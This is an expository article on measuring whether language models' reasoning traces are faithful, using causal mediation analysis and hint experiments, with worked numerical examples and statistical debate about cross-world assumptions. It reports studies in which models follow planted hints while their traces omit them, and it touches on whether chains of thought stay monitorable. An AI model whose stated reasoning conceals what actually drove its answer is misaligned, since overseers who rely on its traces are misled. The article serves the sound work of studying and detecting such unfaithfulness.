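# Defining faithful reasoning in language models without cross-world counterfactuals

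## The causal question behind "the answer depends on the stated reasoning"

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. This text, called a chain of thought or a trace, reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. A trace is faithful if the model actually reached its answer that way. Much of the work on faithfulness relies on the causal claim that the answer depends on the trace, so that different reasoning would have led to a different answer.

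To make the claim exact, researchers have borrowed from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. For a language model, the cause is the prompt (the text the model receives), the intermediate variable is the reasoning trace, and the outcome is the answer. Some statisticians object that the standard definitions in mediation analysis rest on assumptions nobody could test, because they concern two incompatible situations at once. Other definitions avoid those assumptions. The objection may also be weaker for language models, because an experimenter can rerun a model from the same starting point but can't do this with a patient.

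Many published papers already assume the causal claim. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. They estimated that 21.7% treat the trace as a true account of the model's computation and have a method or safety argument that would fail if that account were false. Among medical papers the share was 40%, but that is only 14 of 35 papers.

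### From prompt to answer, one token at a time

A language model produces text in small pieces, or tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, either at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the likeliest, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Write x for the prompt and z₁, z₂, … for the tokens of the output z. In the notation of *CausalFlip* (2026), the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

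p(z | x) = ∏ₜ p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

The output has two parts. Recent reasoning models mark the boundary themselves, with a pair of special tags around the reasoning and the answer after the closing tag, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. Let c be the trace and y the answer. Grouping the factors on either side of the boundary gives

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

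Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, read the two factors as two processes, one generating reasoning from the prompt and the other generating an answer from the prompt and the reasoning together. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every model of this kind, so it cannot distinguish faithful models from unfaithful ones. Importantly, x still appears in the second factor.

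Barez and colleagues use the problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The trace calculates the hypotenuse, 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. When the model writes its final "30", it has access to both the trace and the question. It could copy the number from the last line of the trace. It could also compute the number afresh from the question or recall it from training data, and in either case the trace would not affect the answer. If the prompt also contained someone's mistaken sum of 32, the model could use that instead.

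The architecture leaves all of these routes open. These models use attention, which lets the computation at each new position draw on information stored at earlier positions, so the answer's tokens can attend to the prompt as well as the trace. Wang and colleagues define a faithful process as one in which the prompt makes no further difference once the trace is fixed, that is, p(y | x, c) = p(y | c). They explain that ordinary models do not meet this demanding standard because the prompt helps the model interpret the trace, and because training a trace to determine the answer on its own may produce degenerate traces that simply state the answer. Dependence on the prompt can also be harmless. For example, a trace may conclude "so it is Paris" when the answer must be a letter, and only the prompt shows which letter goes with Paris.

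### The causal graph

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) represent the question as a graph with three variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second when everything else is held fixed.

```
prompt x ────► trace c ────► answer y
    │                           ▲
    └───────────────────────────┘
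```

Left-to-right generation permits all three arrows, since every token may depend on every earlier one. But a model may behave on a particular task as if one arrow were missing. Bao and colleagues tested for this by intervening. They first kept the prompt fixed and damaged the trace, for example by changing its digits. Then they kept the trace fixed and changed the prompt, for example by inserting a remark that favoured a wrong answer.

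The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, differed sharply by task. On the addition of long numbers, damaging the trace hardly changed accuracy (0.782 to 0.764), but a misleading remark in the prompt lowered it to 0.228, even with the trace unchanged. On school word problems, damaging the trace lowered accuracy from 0.742 to 0.018, and the misleading remark had no effect. The same model's answer therefore followed the prompt in addition and the trace in word problems, which makes it hard to speak of a model's faithfulness without naming a task. These tests of statistical significance cannot prove that a causal arrow is absent, because they measure average accuracy, and answers may change in both directions and leave the average where it was.

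### Notation for what would have happened

Statisticians write such claims in terms of potential outcomes, the values a variable would take under different interventions. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, set out the usual notation for a treatment, a mediator (the intermediate variable) and an outcome. The notation below adapts it, with the prompt as the treatment, the trace as the mediator and the answer as the outcome.

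- C(x) is the trace the model writes when the prompt is x.
- Y(x) is the answer it gives when the prompt is x and everything after the prompt takes its course.
- Y(x, c) is the answer it gives when the prompt is x and the trace is the text c, whoever or whatever wrote c.

The composition rule links them: Y(x) = Y(x, C(x)). Setting the trace to C(x), which the model would have written anyway, does not change the answer.

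For a patient, Y(1) might be the blood pressure a month after treatment and Y(0) the blood pressure without it, and the doctor sees one of the two. For a language model Y(x, c) has a plainer meaning: put the text c after the prompt x, let the model continue, and read off the answer. Since the model normally samples its tokens, C(x) and Y(x, c) are random. Their distributions are the two factors from before, p(c | x) and p(y | x, c). An ordinary run draws a trace from the one and then an answer from the other, and the overall chance of an answer is an average over traces:

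p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

Unlike this formula, the potential-outcome notation allows expressions such as Y(x', C(x)), the answer under a second prompt x' with the trace that x would have produced. No ordinary run of the model yields that combination.

### The hint experiment

Most studies of faithfulness create their second prompt by adding a hint to the first. The plain prompt x is a question, usually multiple-choice, and the hinted prompt x' adds a cue that points to one of the answers. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. In one version, according to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's group arranged the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. Models often picked the option in that position, but their traces never mentioned the pattern.

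In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first have the model answer the plain question. They then choose one of the other options at random and add a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor favours it. The model writes a new trace and a new answer. Other versions hide the answer in metadata or mark it with black squares. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve models with six families of hint, including a user's stated opinion, a visual pattern, and information the model ought not to have.

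This design is attractive because the experimenter plants the cause and therefore knows what it is, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives as a reason for using it. In natural text, it is seldom clear which feature of a prompt changed the answer. Many hints point to wrong answers, which also makes the cause easier to identify. *CRoS* (2026) goes further by keeping only questions the model gets right without help, so that a switch to the hinted answer is more likely to be caused by the hint than to be a mistake the model would have made anyway.

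One run per prompt is still weak evidence, because a model that samples its tokens may change its answer by chance. Zaman and Srivastava removed this chance in their basic test by always taking the most likely token. The alternative is to run each prompt many times and compare rates. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran two small models 500 times per question and condition, and a third 200 times, with hints from "a professor", "my friend" or "my dog". With 500 runs, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most about two percentage points. The hints, including the dog's, made the hinted answer more likely. On average, they raised its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other answers combined) by about the same amount for any starting probability between 10% and 90%.

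That regularity makes effects hard to compare across questions, because the same rise in log-odds can change the probability a lot on one question and little on another. A rise of one unit takes an answer from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%. The choice of questions also affects the results. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used 40 questions on which the hint raised the hinted answer's probability by more than ten points. That suits tracing the route of an effect, but the figures then describe questions on which hints work. Newer models still follow hints. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) found that all eleven models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, followed simple hints more often than a no-hint baseline would predict.

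### Dependence, disclosure and plausibility

Definitions of faithfulness usually start from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They trace the term to Harrington and colleagues (1985) and make a distinction that later authors have kept: an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. They argue that a judge using a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend may be worst off when the model's explanation is plausible but unfaithful. They also insist that human ratings of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, and that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree.

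Their definition doesn't specify what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare a text with it. Later work has filled this gap in two ways, which Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) use in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* to sort earlier tests of whole traces. Some measure dependence, or whether the answer depends on the trace, for example by damaging the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Others measure disclosure, or whether the trace reveals the features of the prompt that influenced the answer, for example by planting a hint and searching the trace for a mention of it. Chen and colleagues measured disclosure in 2025 when they reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed only about 25% of the time.

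A trace can disclose what influenced the answer without the answer depending on the trace, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a hint tilts the model toward option B, and the trace never mentions the hint but reaches B through a series of slanted steps. If the answer follows from those steps, it depends on the trace, even though the trace conceals the hint's influence. Now suppose the trace says that the professor chose B and so the answer is B, but the model would have answered B with the trace deleted. This trace discloses the influence, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Both traces might look sensible to a reader, and so might a derivation that has no effect on the model's answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) makes the general point that an answer can need its trace while the trace omits prompt information that mattered.

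Barez and colleagues require both properties, along with several more, before calling a trace faithful. Others dispute that a trace must mention a hint at all. The various measures are also not interchangeable in practice; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that they capture distinct facets and belong together as a family. Causal mediation analysis addresses dependence. It can measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace without requiring anyone to read the trace.

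### A worked example

In an invented example, a plain prompt x asks a multiple-choice question, and a hinted prompt x' adds a hint that points to a wrong option. "Plain" traces are generated from x and "hinted" traces from x'. An experimenter pairs each prompt with each kind of trace and records the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over many traces.

| | Plain trace, C(x) | Hinted trace, C(x') |
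|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt, x** | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **Hinted prompt, x'** | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Two of the cells come from ordinary runs. By composition, the plain prompt with its own traces is simply Y(x), and the hinted prompt with its own traces is Y(x'). Their difference is the total effect of the hint, the change in the answer when the prompt changes and everything after it follows. With h for the hinted answer,

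P(Y(x') = h) − P(Y(x) = h) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

The total effect can be estimated by running the model enough times on each of the two prompts, and nobody disputes what it means. But it doesn't show how the hint changes the answer. The effect could be 0.80 because the hint works entirely by changing the trace, or because the model uses the hint directly from the prompt and writes a trace that has no effect on the answer.

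Any statement about the route has to use the mixed cells, 0.40 and 0.55, which the definitions interpret differently. The 0.40 could describe single runs, meaning what each run on the plain prompt would have answered if the hint had been present and its trace had stayed the same. Natural direct and indirect effects use this reading. The 0.40 could also describe a procedure in which an experimenter collects traces from the plain prompt, pastes them after the hinted prompt, and counts the answers. An experimenter can do this, but the count may not show what the single runs would have done. Many statisticians think no experiment could settle the equivalent question for patients.

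## Natural direct and indirect effects, and their use on reasoning traces

Natural effects, which require reading the table's mixed cells as claims about single runs, come from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate an exposure's direct effect on disease from its effect through an intermediate condition. They showed that the most common method, adjusting for the intermediate condition, can give biased answers. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, built on their work, called the effects "natural" and argued that they address practical questions that other definitions do not.

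### The case for natural effects

The simplest way to isolate a direct effect is to fix the mediator at one chosen value and see whether the cause still changes the outcome. For a trace, this means placing the same text after the plain prompt and the hinted prompt and comparing the answers. The result, called a controlled direct effect, depends on the chosen text. Pearl gives the example of a treatment that works only together with aspirin. The treatment causes headaches, so the patient takes aspirin only when treated. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin either way, the treatment helps, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps aspirin at the level the patient would take without treatment, which is none.

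Defenders of natural effects want to know how much of an effect passed through a path in the actual case, which can't be learned by setting the mediator to a chosen value. American discrimination law involves a similar question. Pearl quotes a 1996 appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" includes the qualifications the person really had. If an employer prefers men only among average candidates, a test that gave every applicant excellent qualifications would find no discrimination, although many of the real applicants suffered it.

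In Pearl's version of the example, men are the reference group and qualifications are the mediator. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications and employers still treated them as men.

For the hint experiment, with h again for the hinted answer, the definitions are

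NDE = P(Y(x', C(x)) = h) − P(Y(x) = h)

NIE = P(Y(x, C(x')) = h) − P(Y(x) = h)

The natural direct effect is the change in the model's answer when the hint is added but the trace is kept as the model would have written it without the hint. The natural indirect effect is the change when the prompt has no hint but the model is given the trace it would have written with one. The indirect effect has no controlled version. An experimenter can block the path through the trace by fixing the trace, but the direct path has no variable on it to fix.

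In Pearl's example, a manufacturer that removes the drug's headache side effect can use the average natural direct effect to predict whether the drug will still work for people who take varying amounts of aspirin for their own reasons. Similarly, the 0.40 is a prediction of how often a model would give the hinted answer if its developers stopped the hint from influencing the trace but left it in the prompt.

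Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) argue in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that the main appeal of natural effects is that they combine to give the total effect whatever the shape of the relationships between the variables. Older methods, which multiplied regression coefficients along a path, relied on linear models. Natural effects allow the influence of the prompt to depend on the trace, and they work for ratios as well as differences. In the running example, the hint raises the probability of the hinted answer from 0.10 to 0.90, a factor of 9. Adding the hint while keeping the plain trace multiplies the probability by 4, and then switching to the hinted trace multiplies it by 2.25.

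### The mediation formula

To estimate natural effects, researchers need a formula that uses only quantities from ordinary runs. The derivation for the mixed cell Y(x', C(x)) has three steps.

1. Sort the runs by the trace c that each would write on the plain prompt. Where C(x) = c, the answer Y(x', C(x)) is simply Y(x', c), so

 P(Y(x', C(x)) = h) = Σ_c P(Y(x', c) = h and C(x) = c)

2. Replace the probability of both events together with the product of their separate probabilities:

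 = Σ_c P(Y(x', c) = h) P(C(x) = c)  **← uses cross-world independence**

3. Write each factor as a distribution that the model supplies:

 = Σ_c p(h | x', c) p(c | x)

Step 2 is valid if Y(x', c) is independent of C(x) for every trace c. Pearl's more general condition requires this independence only among units with the same background characteristics. He also shows that the condition always holds in causal models without cycles where the unobserved influences on different variables are independent of one another. Some statisticians dispute this independence assumption as untestable, because no one can observe Y(x', c) and C(x) together.

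Subtracting P(Y(x) = h) gives the direct effect, and the same steps with the prompts exchanged give the indirect effect:

NDE = Σ_c [p(h | x', c) − p(h | x, c)] p(c | x)

NIE = Σ_c p(h | x, c) [p(c | x') − p(c | x)]

*Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) calls the expression for the direct effect the mediation formula, a name that is now common. One can estimate the formula's sum over all possible traces by transplanting a sample of plain traces to the hinted prompt and averaging the results.

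We can apply the formula to the running example by assuming that every trace is either slanted towards the hinted option or even-handed. Suppose one in six traces is slanted on the plain prompt, and all traces are slanted on the hinted prompt. The probability of the hinted answer is then as follows.

| | After an even-handed trace | After a slanted trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | 0.01 | 0.55 |
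| **Hinted prompt** | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The formula gives 5/6 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.90 = 0.40, the value in the mixed cell. Under the same formula, the natural direct effect of the hint is the average of its controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each kind of trace occurs on the plain prompt. The controlled direct effect is 0.29 with an even-handed trace and 0.35 with a slanted one, so the weighted average is 0.30.

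Without step 2, the same probabilities would only place the mixed cell between 0.20 and 0.47. It would be lowest if the runs that write slanted traces on the plain prompt were also the least likely to follow the hint after such a trace. The natural direct effect could then be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.37, and the assumption narrows this range to 0.30.

### Pure effects, total effects and interaction

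Pearl measures both effects from the same starting point, the plain prompt with its own trace. An experimenter could also start from the hinted prompt with its own trace and measure how much the hint adds when the hinted trace is already in place. Robins and Greenland called the first version pure and the second total. The values for the running table are below.

| Effect | What changes | Value |
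|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | The hint is added, with the plain trace in place | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Pure indirect | The hinted trace replaces the plain one, without the hint | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 |
| Total direct | The hint is added, with the hinted trace in place | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |
| Total indirect | The hinted trace replaces the plain one, with the hint | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Interaction | Remainder after both pure effects | 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.05 |

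The two pure effects add up to 0.75, which is 0.05 less than the total effect of 0.80. The difference is the interaction, the extra effect when the hint and the hinted trace are both present. A full decomposition has to include it. Adding it to the indirect effect gives a direct effect of 0.30 and an indirect effect of 0.50, so the trace's share of the total is 62.5%. Adding it to the direct effect instead gives 0.35 and 0.45, and the trace's share is about 56%. Reporting the interaction separately avoids this choice.

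The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect, while Steen and Vansteelandt use it for the total indirect effect. Both use "natural direct effect" for the pure direct effect. In the running example, "natural indirect effect" could mean 0.45 or 0.50, so readers have to check which formula is used.

The difference is small here, but it can be large. Suppose the hinted answer has probability 0.90 when the hint is in the prompt and the trace also favors that answer, and 0.10 in the other three combinations of prompt and trace. Both pure effects are then zero and both total effects are 0.80. If either the hint or the trace is enough by itself, the probability is 0.10 only for the plain prompt with its plain trace, and 0.90 otherwise. Both pure effects are then 0.80 and both total effects are zero. A researcher who measured only the pure indirect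 effect could conclude that the trace did nothing in the first case, where it was necessary, and one who measured only the total indirect effect could conclude the same in the second, where it was sufficient.

The same problem arises in activation patching, where researchers run a language model on one input, replace one internal component's output with its output on another input, and measure how much the model's answer changes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two usual ways of doing this measure different effects. "Denoising" runs the model on the corrupted input and restores the component's clean value, which gives the pure indirect effect. "Noising" runs the model on the clean input and inserts the corrupted value, which gives the total indirect effect, including the interaction. If the plain prompt is the baseline, transplanting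 a hinted trace to the plain prompt corresponds to denoising, and transplanting a plain trace to the hinted prompt corresponds to noising.

One of their examples is an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. The task is to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the measure is how strongly the model favours that name. The head's pure indirect effect was +2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, but its interaction was −2.281, so its total indirect effect was only +0.294, which ranked twelfth. Restoring this head in a corrupted run makes the model favour the correct name much more strongly, while corrupting it in a clean run weakens that preference only slightly. Other heads had pure indirect effects near zero and contributed only when the rest of the model was also processing the clean input.

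In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later layer often increased its contribution, partly compensating for the loss.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also worked out when the choice matters. The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and of the rest of the network are additive, and it tends to be small if the two inputs are alike. When the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the inputs differed more, the correlation was 0.15. These results concern activations, not sampled text, but they are a reason for caution about hints, because a hint may add only one sentence to the prompt and still lead to an entirely different trace.

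### Measuring natural effects on reasoning traces

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applied these definitions to reasoning traces by changing the question. For example, GPT-4 replaced Vulcan with Neptune in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", and the model under test wrote a trace for each version. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell when they swapped only the trace (the indirect effect) or only the question (the direct effect). On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56.3 points with the swapped trace and by 1.0 with the swapped question. GPT-4's fell by 21.0 points with the swapped trace and by 30.0 with the swapped question. On yes-or-no questions like the one about Poseidon, GPT-4 depended more on the trace, and its accuracy fell by 40.0 points with the swapped trace and by 22.2 with the swapped question.

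A trace about Neptune would be unusual after a question about Vulcan, so a model's response to that pairing may not reveal much about its ordinary behaviour. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, found a similar problem with AI agents, which act in a sequence of steps. To measure one step's direct effect, Mahale changes that step and keeps all later steps as they were. In a simple invented agent, the agent would have taken those later steps only about one time in ten after the change. Mahale therefore reports this probability alongside the effect. Comparing prompts with and without a hint reduces the mismatch, because both prompts ask the same question.

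Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They started with three small models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and gemma-3-4b-it) and three sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions (OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy). They then repeated the test on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA with a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-32B, a model trained to reason at length.

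Besides the Stanford professor's opinion, they used two less conspicuous hints. The metadata hint gives the answer in XML code. The black squares hint marks the correct option in a few solved examples before the question, and then the suggested option in the question itself. The models always chose the most likely token, so each prompt had only one trace and the sum in the mediation formula had only one term.

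Let c be the trace from the plain prompt x, let c' be the trace from the hinted prompt x', and let p_h be the probability of the hinted answer. In this notation their two formulas are

NDE = E[p_h(x', c) − p_h(x, c)]

NIE = E[p_h(x, c') − p_h(x, c)]

where E is an average over questions. With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer differed from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Neither route dominated overall. The direct effect was clearly larger for gemma-3-4b-it on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The other hints gave a clearer pattern: the direct effect generally dominated with metadata, and the indirect effect with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava's explanation is that metadata simply gives the answer away,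 so the model can use it without any reasoning, whereas the subtler squares leave more for the trace to do.

The black squares result rests on few cases because that hint rarely changed the models' answers. It moved gemma-3-4b-it to the hinted answer on 69 of 2,376 ARC-Easy questions, compared with 2,282 for the metadata hint. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed its answer on only 6 of 500 OpenbookQA questions. The mediation analysis concerns answers that the hint changed, so the comparison between hints is partly a comparison between different sets of questions.

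Both formulas subtract the same baseline, p_h(x, c), so Zaman and Srivastava measured two pure effects. These may not add up to the total effect, so their sizes can't be treated as shares of it. The finding about which route had the larger effect is more reliable, because moving from pure to total effects adds the same interaction to both and leaves the difference between them unchanged (0.15 either way in the running example). Computing the interaction would have required no extra runs, because the one missing cell, p_h(x', c'), comes from the ordinary run on the hinted prompt.

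That number would be especially useful for Qwen-3-32B. With the metadata hint, its indirect effects were negative on both question sets. The hinted trace, placed after the plain prompt, made the hinted answer less likely than the plain trace did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that traces may play a suppressive role in reasoning models. The trace may have supported the original answer, and the model may then have taken the hinted one straight from the metadata. But a pure indirect effect measures the trace's effect only when the hint is absent. If the interaction was positive and large enough, the same trace could have raised the hinted answer's probability when the metadata was present.

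Negative effects also make percentages misleading. If the direct effect were 0.60 and the indirect effect −0.20, with no interaction, the direct effect would be 150% of the total. Mahale shows that ranking components by such shares can place a component whose direct and indirect effects have opposite signs above one that acts entirely through the mediator.

The study's claim about *unmentioned* hints depends on detecting mentions correctly, and the language model used as a judge did this poorly. Zaman and Srivastava checked it against their own labels for 100 traces and report 80% accuracy, 36% precision and 31% recall. Those rates imply that 16 of the traces acknowledged the hint's influence, and that the judge found five of them and wrongly flagged nine others. A judge that always answered "no" would have scored 84% accuracy. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces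 that contained no hint-related words, and the conclusions held. They seem to have used word matching in the mediation analysis too, since they dropped Qwen-3-32B's OpenbookQA results for the professor hint because every trace contained such words. The judge's mistakes affect only which traces are classed as not mentioning the hint. They don't change the measured effect of any trace or bear on whether failing to mention the hint makes a trace unfaithful.

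The indirect effect also needs careful interpretation because the sample traces in the paper all end by naming an option. When a hinted trace that ends "the answer is A" follows the plain prompt, the model may just copy the last line. This would still be a real effect of the trace, but we would learn little from it about the earlier reasoning.

Macar and colleagues tested for this using traces that followed a hint without mentioning it. They placed longer and longer opening portions of these traces after the same prompt without the hint, and had the model write the rest many times. On most questions, the hinted answer became more common gradually as the portion grew, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint's influence had built up well before the trace stated its answer. The hint also affected how often the models reconsidered. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind,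 appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

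## The objection that cross-world assumptions cannot be tested

The usual derivation of the mediation formula assumes cross-world independence, which means that the answer under one prompt, with the trace fixed at any value, is independent of the trace the model would have written under the other prompt. Statisticians debated this assumption long before anyone applied it to language models. Their examples come from medicine, so let A be the treatment (1 if a patient gets it, 0 if not), M the mediator and Y the outcome. The natural direct effect requires the average of Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with treatment when the mediator stays at the level it would have had without treatment.

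To observe Y(1, M(0)) for one patient, a doctor would have to withhold the treatment to measure M(0), then give the same patient the treatment over the same period while holding the mediator at that level. This is impossible because the patient can't live through that period twice. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, conclude that no experiment on the treatment and the mediator corresponds to this quantity, even if the experimenter can set both at will.

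That alone would not be decisive, because randomised trials estimate the average total effect Y(1) − Y(0) even though no doctor can observe it for one patient either. This works because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, which makes the treatment independent of how each patient would respond. The usual derivation for natural effects also needs Y(1, m) to be independent of M(0). Both describe how the same patient would respond, and no coin toss can make them independent. Robins and colleagues object, more seriously, that this independence can fail without any trial on A, M and Y revealing it.

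### The exception: a crossover trial without carryover

A crossover trial gives each person both treatments, one after the other. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, report that Robins and Greenland allowed for one experiment that could check the assumption, a crossover trial without carryover effects. It would have three steps:

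1. Withhold the treatment and record the mediator, M(0), and the outcome, Y(0).
2. Return the person and their circumstances to the state they were in before step 1.
3. Give the treatment, set the mediator to the value recorded in step 1, and record the outcome.

The outcome in step 3 is Y(1, M(0)) for that person. Subtracting Y(0) and averaging over many people gives the natural direct effect without any independence assumption. Researchers could also test the independence assumption by repeating steps 2 and 3 with other values of the mediator and checking whether the outcomes are related to M(0).

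The experiment depends on step 2. Doctors do run crossover trials, for example of two migraine drugs with a gap between them to let the first wear off. But when patients take the second drug, they are older, remember the first drug and may have a different kind of migraine. If any such change affects the mediator or the outcome, step 3 no longer measures what would have happened in step 1 with the treatment. Robins and colleagues accept the exception but think valid trials of this kind are rare.

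### Dawid's wider objection

The statistician Philip Dawid went further in 2000 and argued that statistics should do without counterfactuals altogether. Data on treated and untreated patients show how outcomes are distributed in each group, but not how the two possible outcomes are paired in any one patient. If half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have cured half of them and harmed the other half. Dawid held that a doctor choosing a treatment needs only the two distributions, and that conclusions which depend on the pairing have no empirical basis. He also criticised the idea that a patient's response to each treatment is settled in advance, which he called fatalism.

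This criticism applies to Y(1, M(0)), which combines one patient's responses to two treatments, but not to the total effect, which compares two distributions that trials can estimate. Robins and colleagues take a narrower position, keeping potential outcomes and rejecting only the independence assumptions that link different worlds.

### Two causal models behind the same graph

Pearl and Robins can draw the same graph, with arrows from A to M, from M to Y and from A to Y, and mean different things by it. Both can write the graph as structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its causes:

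M = f_M(A, ε_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y)

The error terms ε_M and ε_Y stand for everything else that influences the mediator and the outcome. Replacing A with a chosen value gives the potential outcomes, so M(0) = f_M(0, ε_M) and Y(1, m) = f_Y(1, m, ε_Y).

Pearl's nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors (NPSEM-IE) assumes that the error terms are independent of one another. A patient's ε_M is the same with or without the treatment. If ε_M is independent of ε_Y, then M(0) and M(1) are both independent of Y(1, m), so cross-world independence follows.

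Robins's model dates from 1986 and has an even longer name, the finest fully randomised causally interpretable structured tree graph (FFRCISTG). It requires independence only between variables that could occur together under one value of the treatment. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, define the two models in a way that makes the difference easy to see. With ⊥ for "is independent of",

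independent-error model: A ⊥ M(a') ⊥ Y(a, m) for all a, a' and m

single-world model: A ⊥ M(a) ⊥ Y(a, m) for all a and m

The two models differ only in the prime on a'. Any population that satisfies the independent-error model also satisfies the single-world model, but the reverse is not true.

Independence can hold within each world but fail across worlds if some factor affects the mediator only in untreated patients and the outcome only in treated patients. Andrews and Didelez call this factor a cross-world confounder. It connects M(0) with Y(1, m), but not M(0) with Y(0, m) or M(1) with Y(1, m). An ordinary confounder affects the mediator and the outcome under the same treatment, so it can show up in data.

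### The river-blindness example

Robins and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In the first, researchers randomly select people from a poor district for a trial. The drug kills the parasite's larvae, but in some patients the dying larvae provoke an immune reaction that damages the eye, so the trial has a clinic that offers immune suppressants. The second study follows a sample of people outside the trial, who have no clinic but can buy ivermectin in local shops.

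Here A is 1 for people in the trial, M is 1 for people who take ivermectin, and Y is 1 for people with poor vision nine months later. In the trial, researchers assign ivermectin at random and everyone complies, while outside it people decide for themselves. The direct effect of A is the change in people's vision that access to the clinic would cause if they took ivermectin exactly as they do when they have to buy it.

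How inclined people are to take medicine is a cross-world confounder. Outside the trial, this inclination affects who takes ivermectin but has no other effect on vision, because there are no immune suppressants to take. Inside the trial, it doesn't affect who gets ivermectin, but it does affect vision, because people who are more inclined to take medicine use the clinic.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the population is inclined to take medicine. Outside the trial, 80% of the inclined people and 20% of the others buy ivermectin, so half of all people take it. Without ivermectin, 60% of people end up with poor vision. Ivermectin alone reduces this to 50%, and ivermectin with immune suppressants reduces it to 10%. In the trial, everyone who is inclined accepts the suppressants and nobody else does, so 30% of the people given ivermectin end up with poor vision.

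An analyst who knows only A, M and Y could check for confounding with a four-arm trial that randomises both access to the clinic and ivermectin. If a common cause affected both ivermectin use and vision in either original study, that study's rates of poor vision would differ from those in the new trial.

| | Original studies | Four-arm trial |
|---|---|---|
| **No clinic, no ivermectin** | 60% | 60% |
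| **No clinic, ivermectin** | 50% | 50% |
| **Clinic, no ivermectin** | 60% | 60% |
| **Clinic, ivermectin** | 30% | 30% |

The rates match in every arm, and the analyst correctly concludes that there is no confounding within either setting. The mediation formula then combines the clinic's rates with the rate of ivermectin use outside the trial:

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45

But most people who buy ivermectin would also use the clinic. With access to the clinic and their own choice of ivermectin, the inclined people would have poor vision at a rate of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. The rate for the others would be 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58. The true average is 0.39. Since 55% of people outside the trial have poor vision, the clinic's natural direct effect is a reduction of 16 percentage points, but the formula gives only 10.

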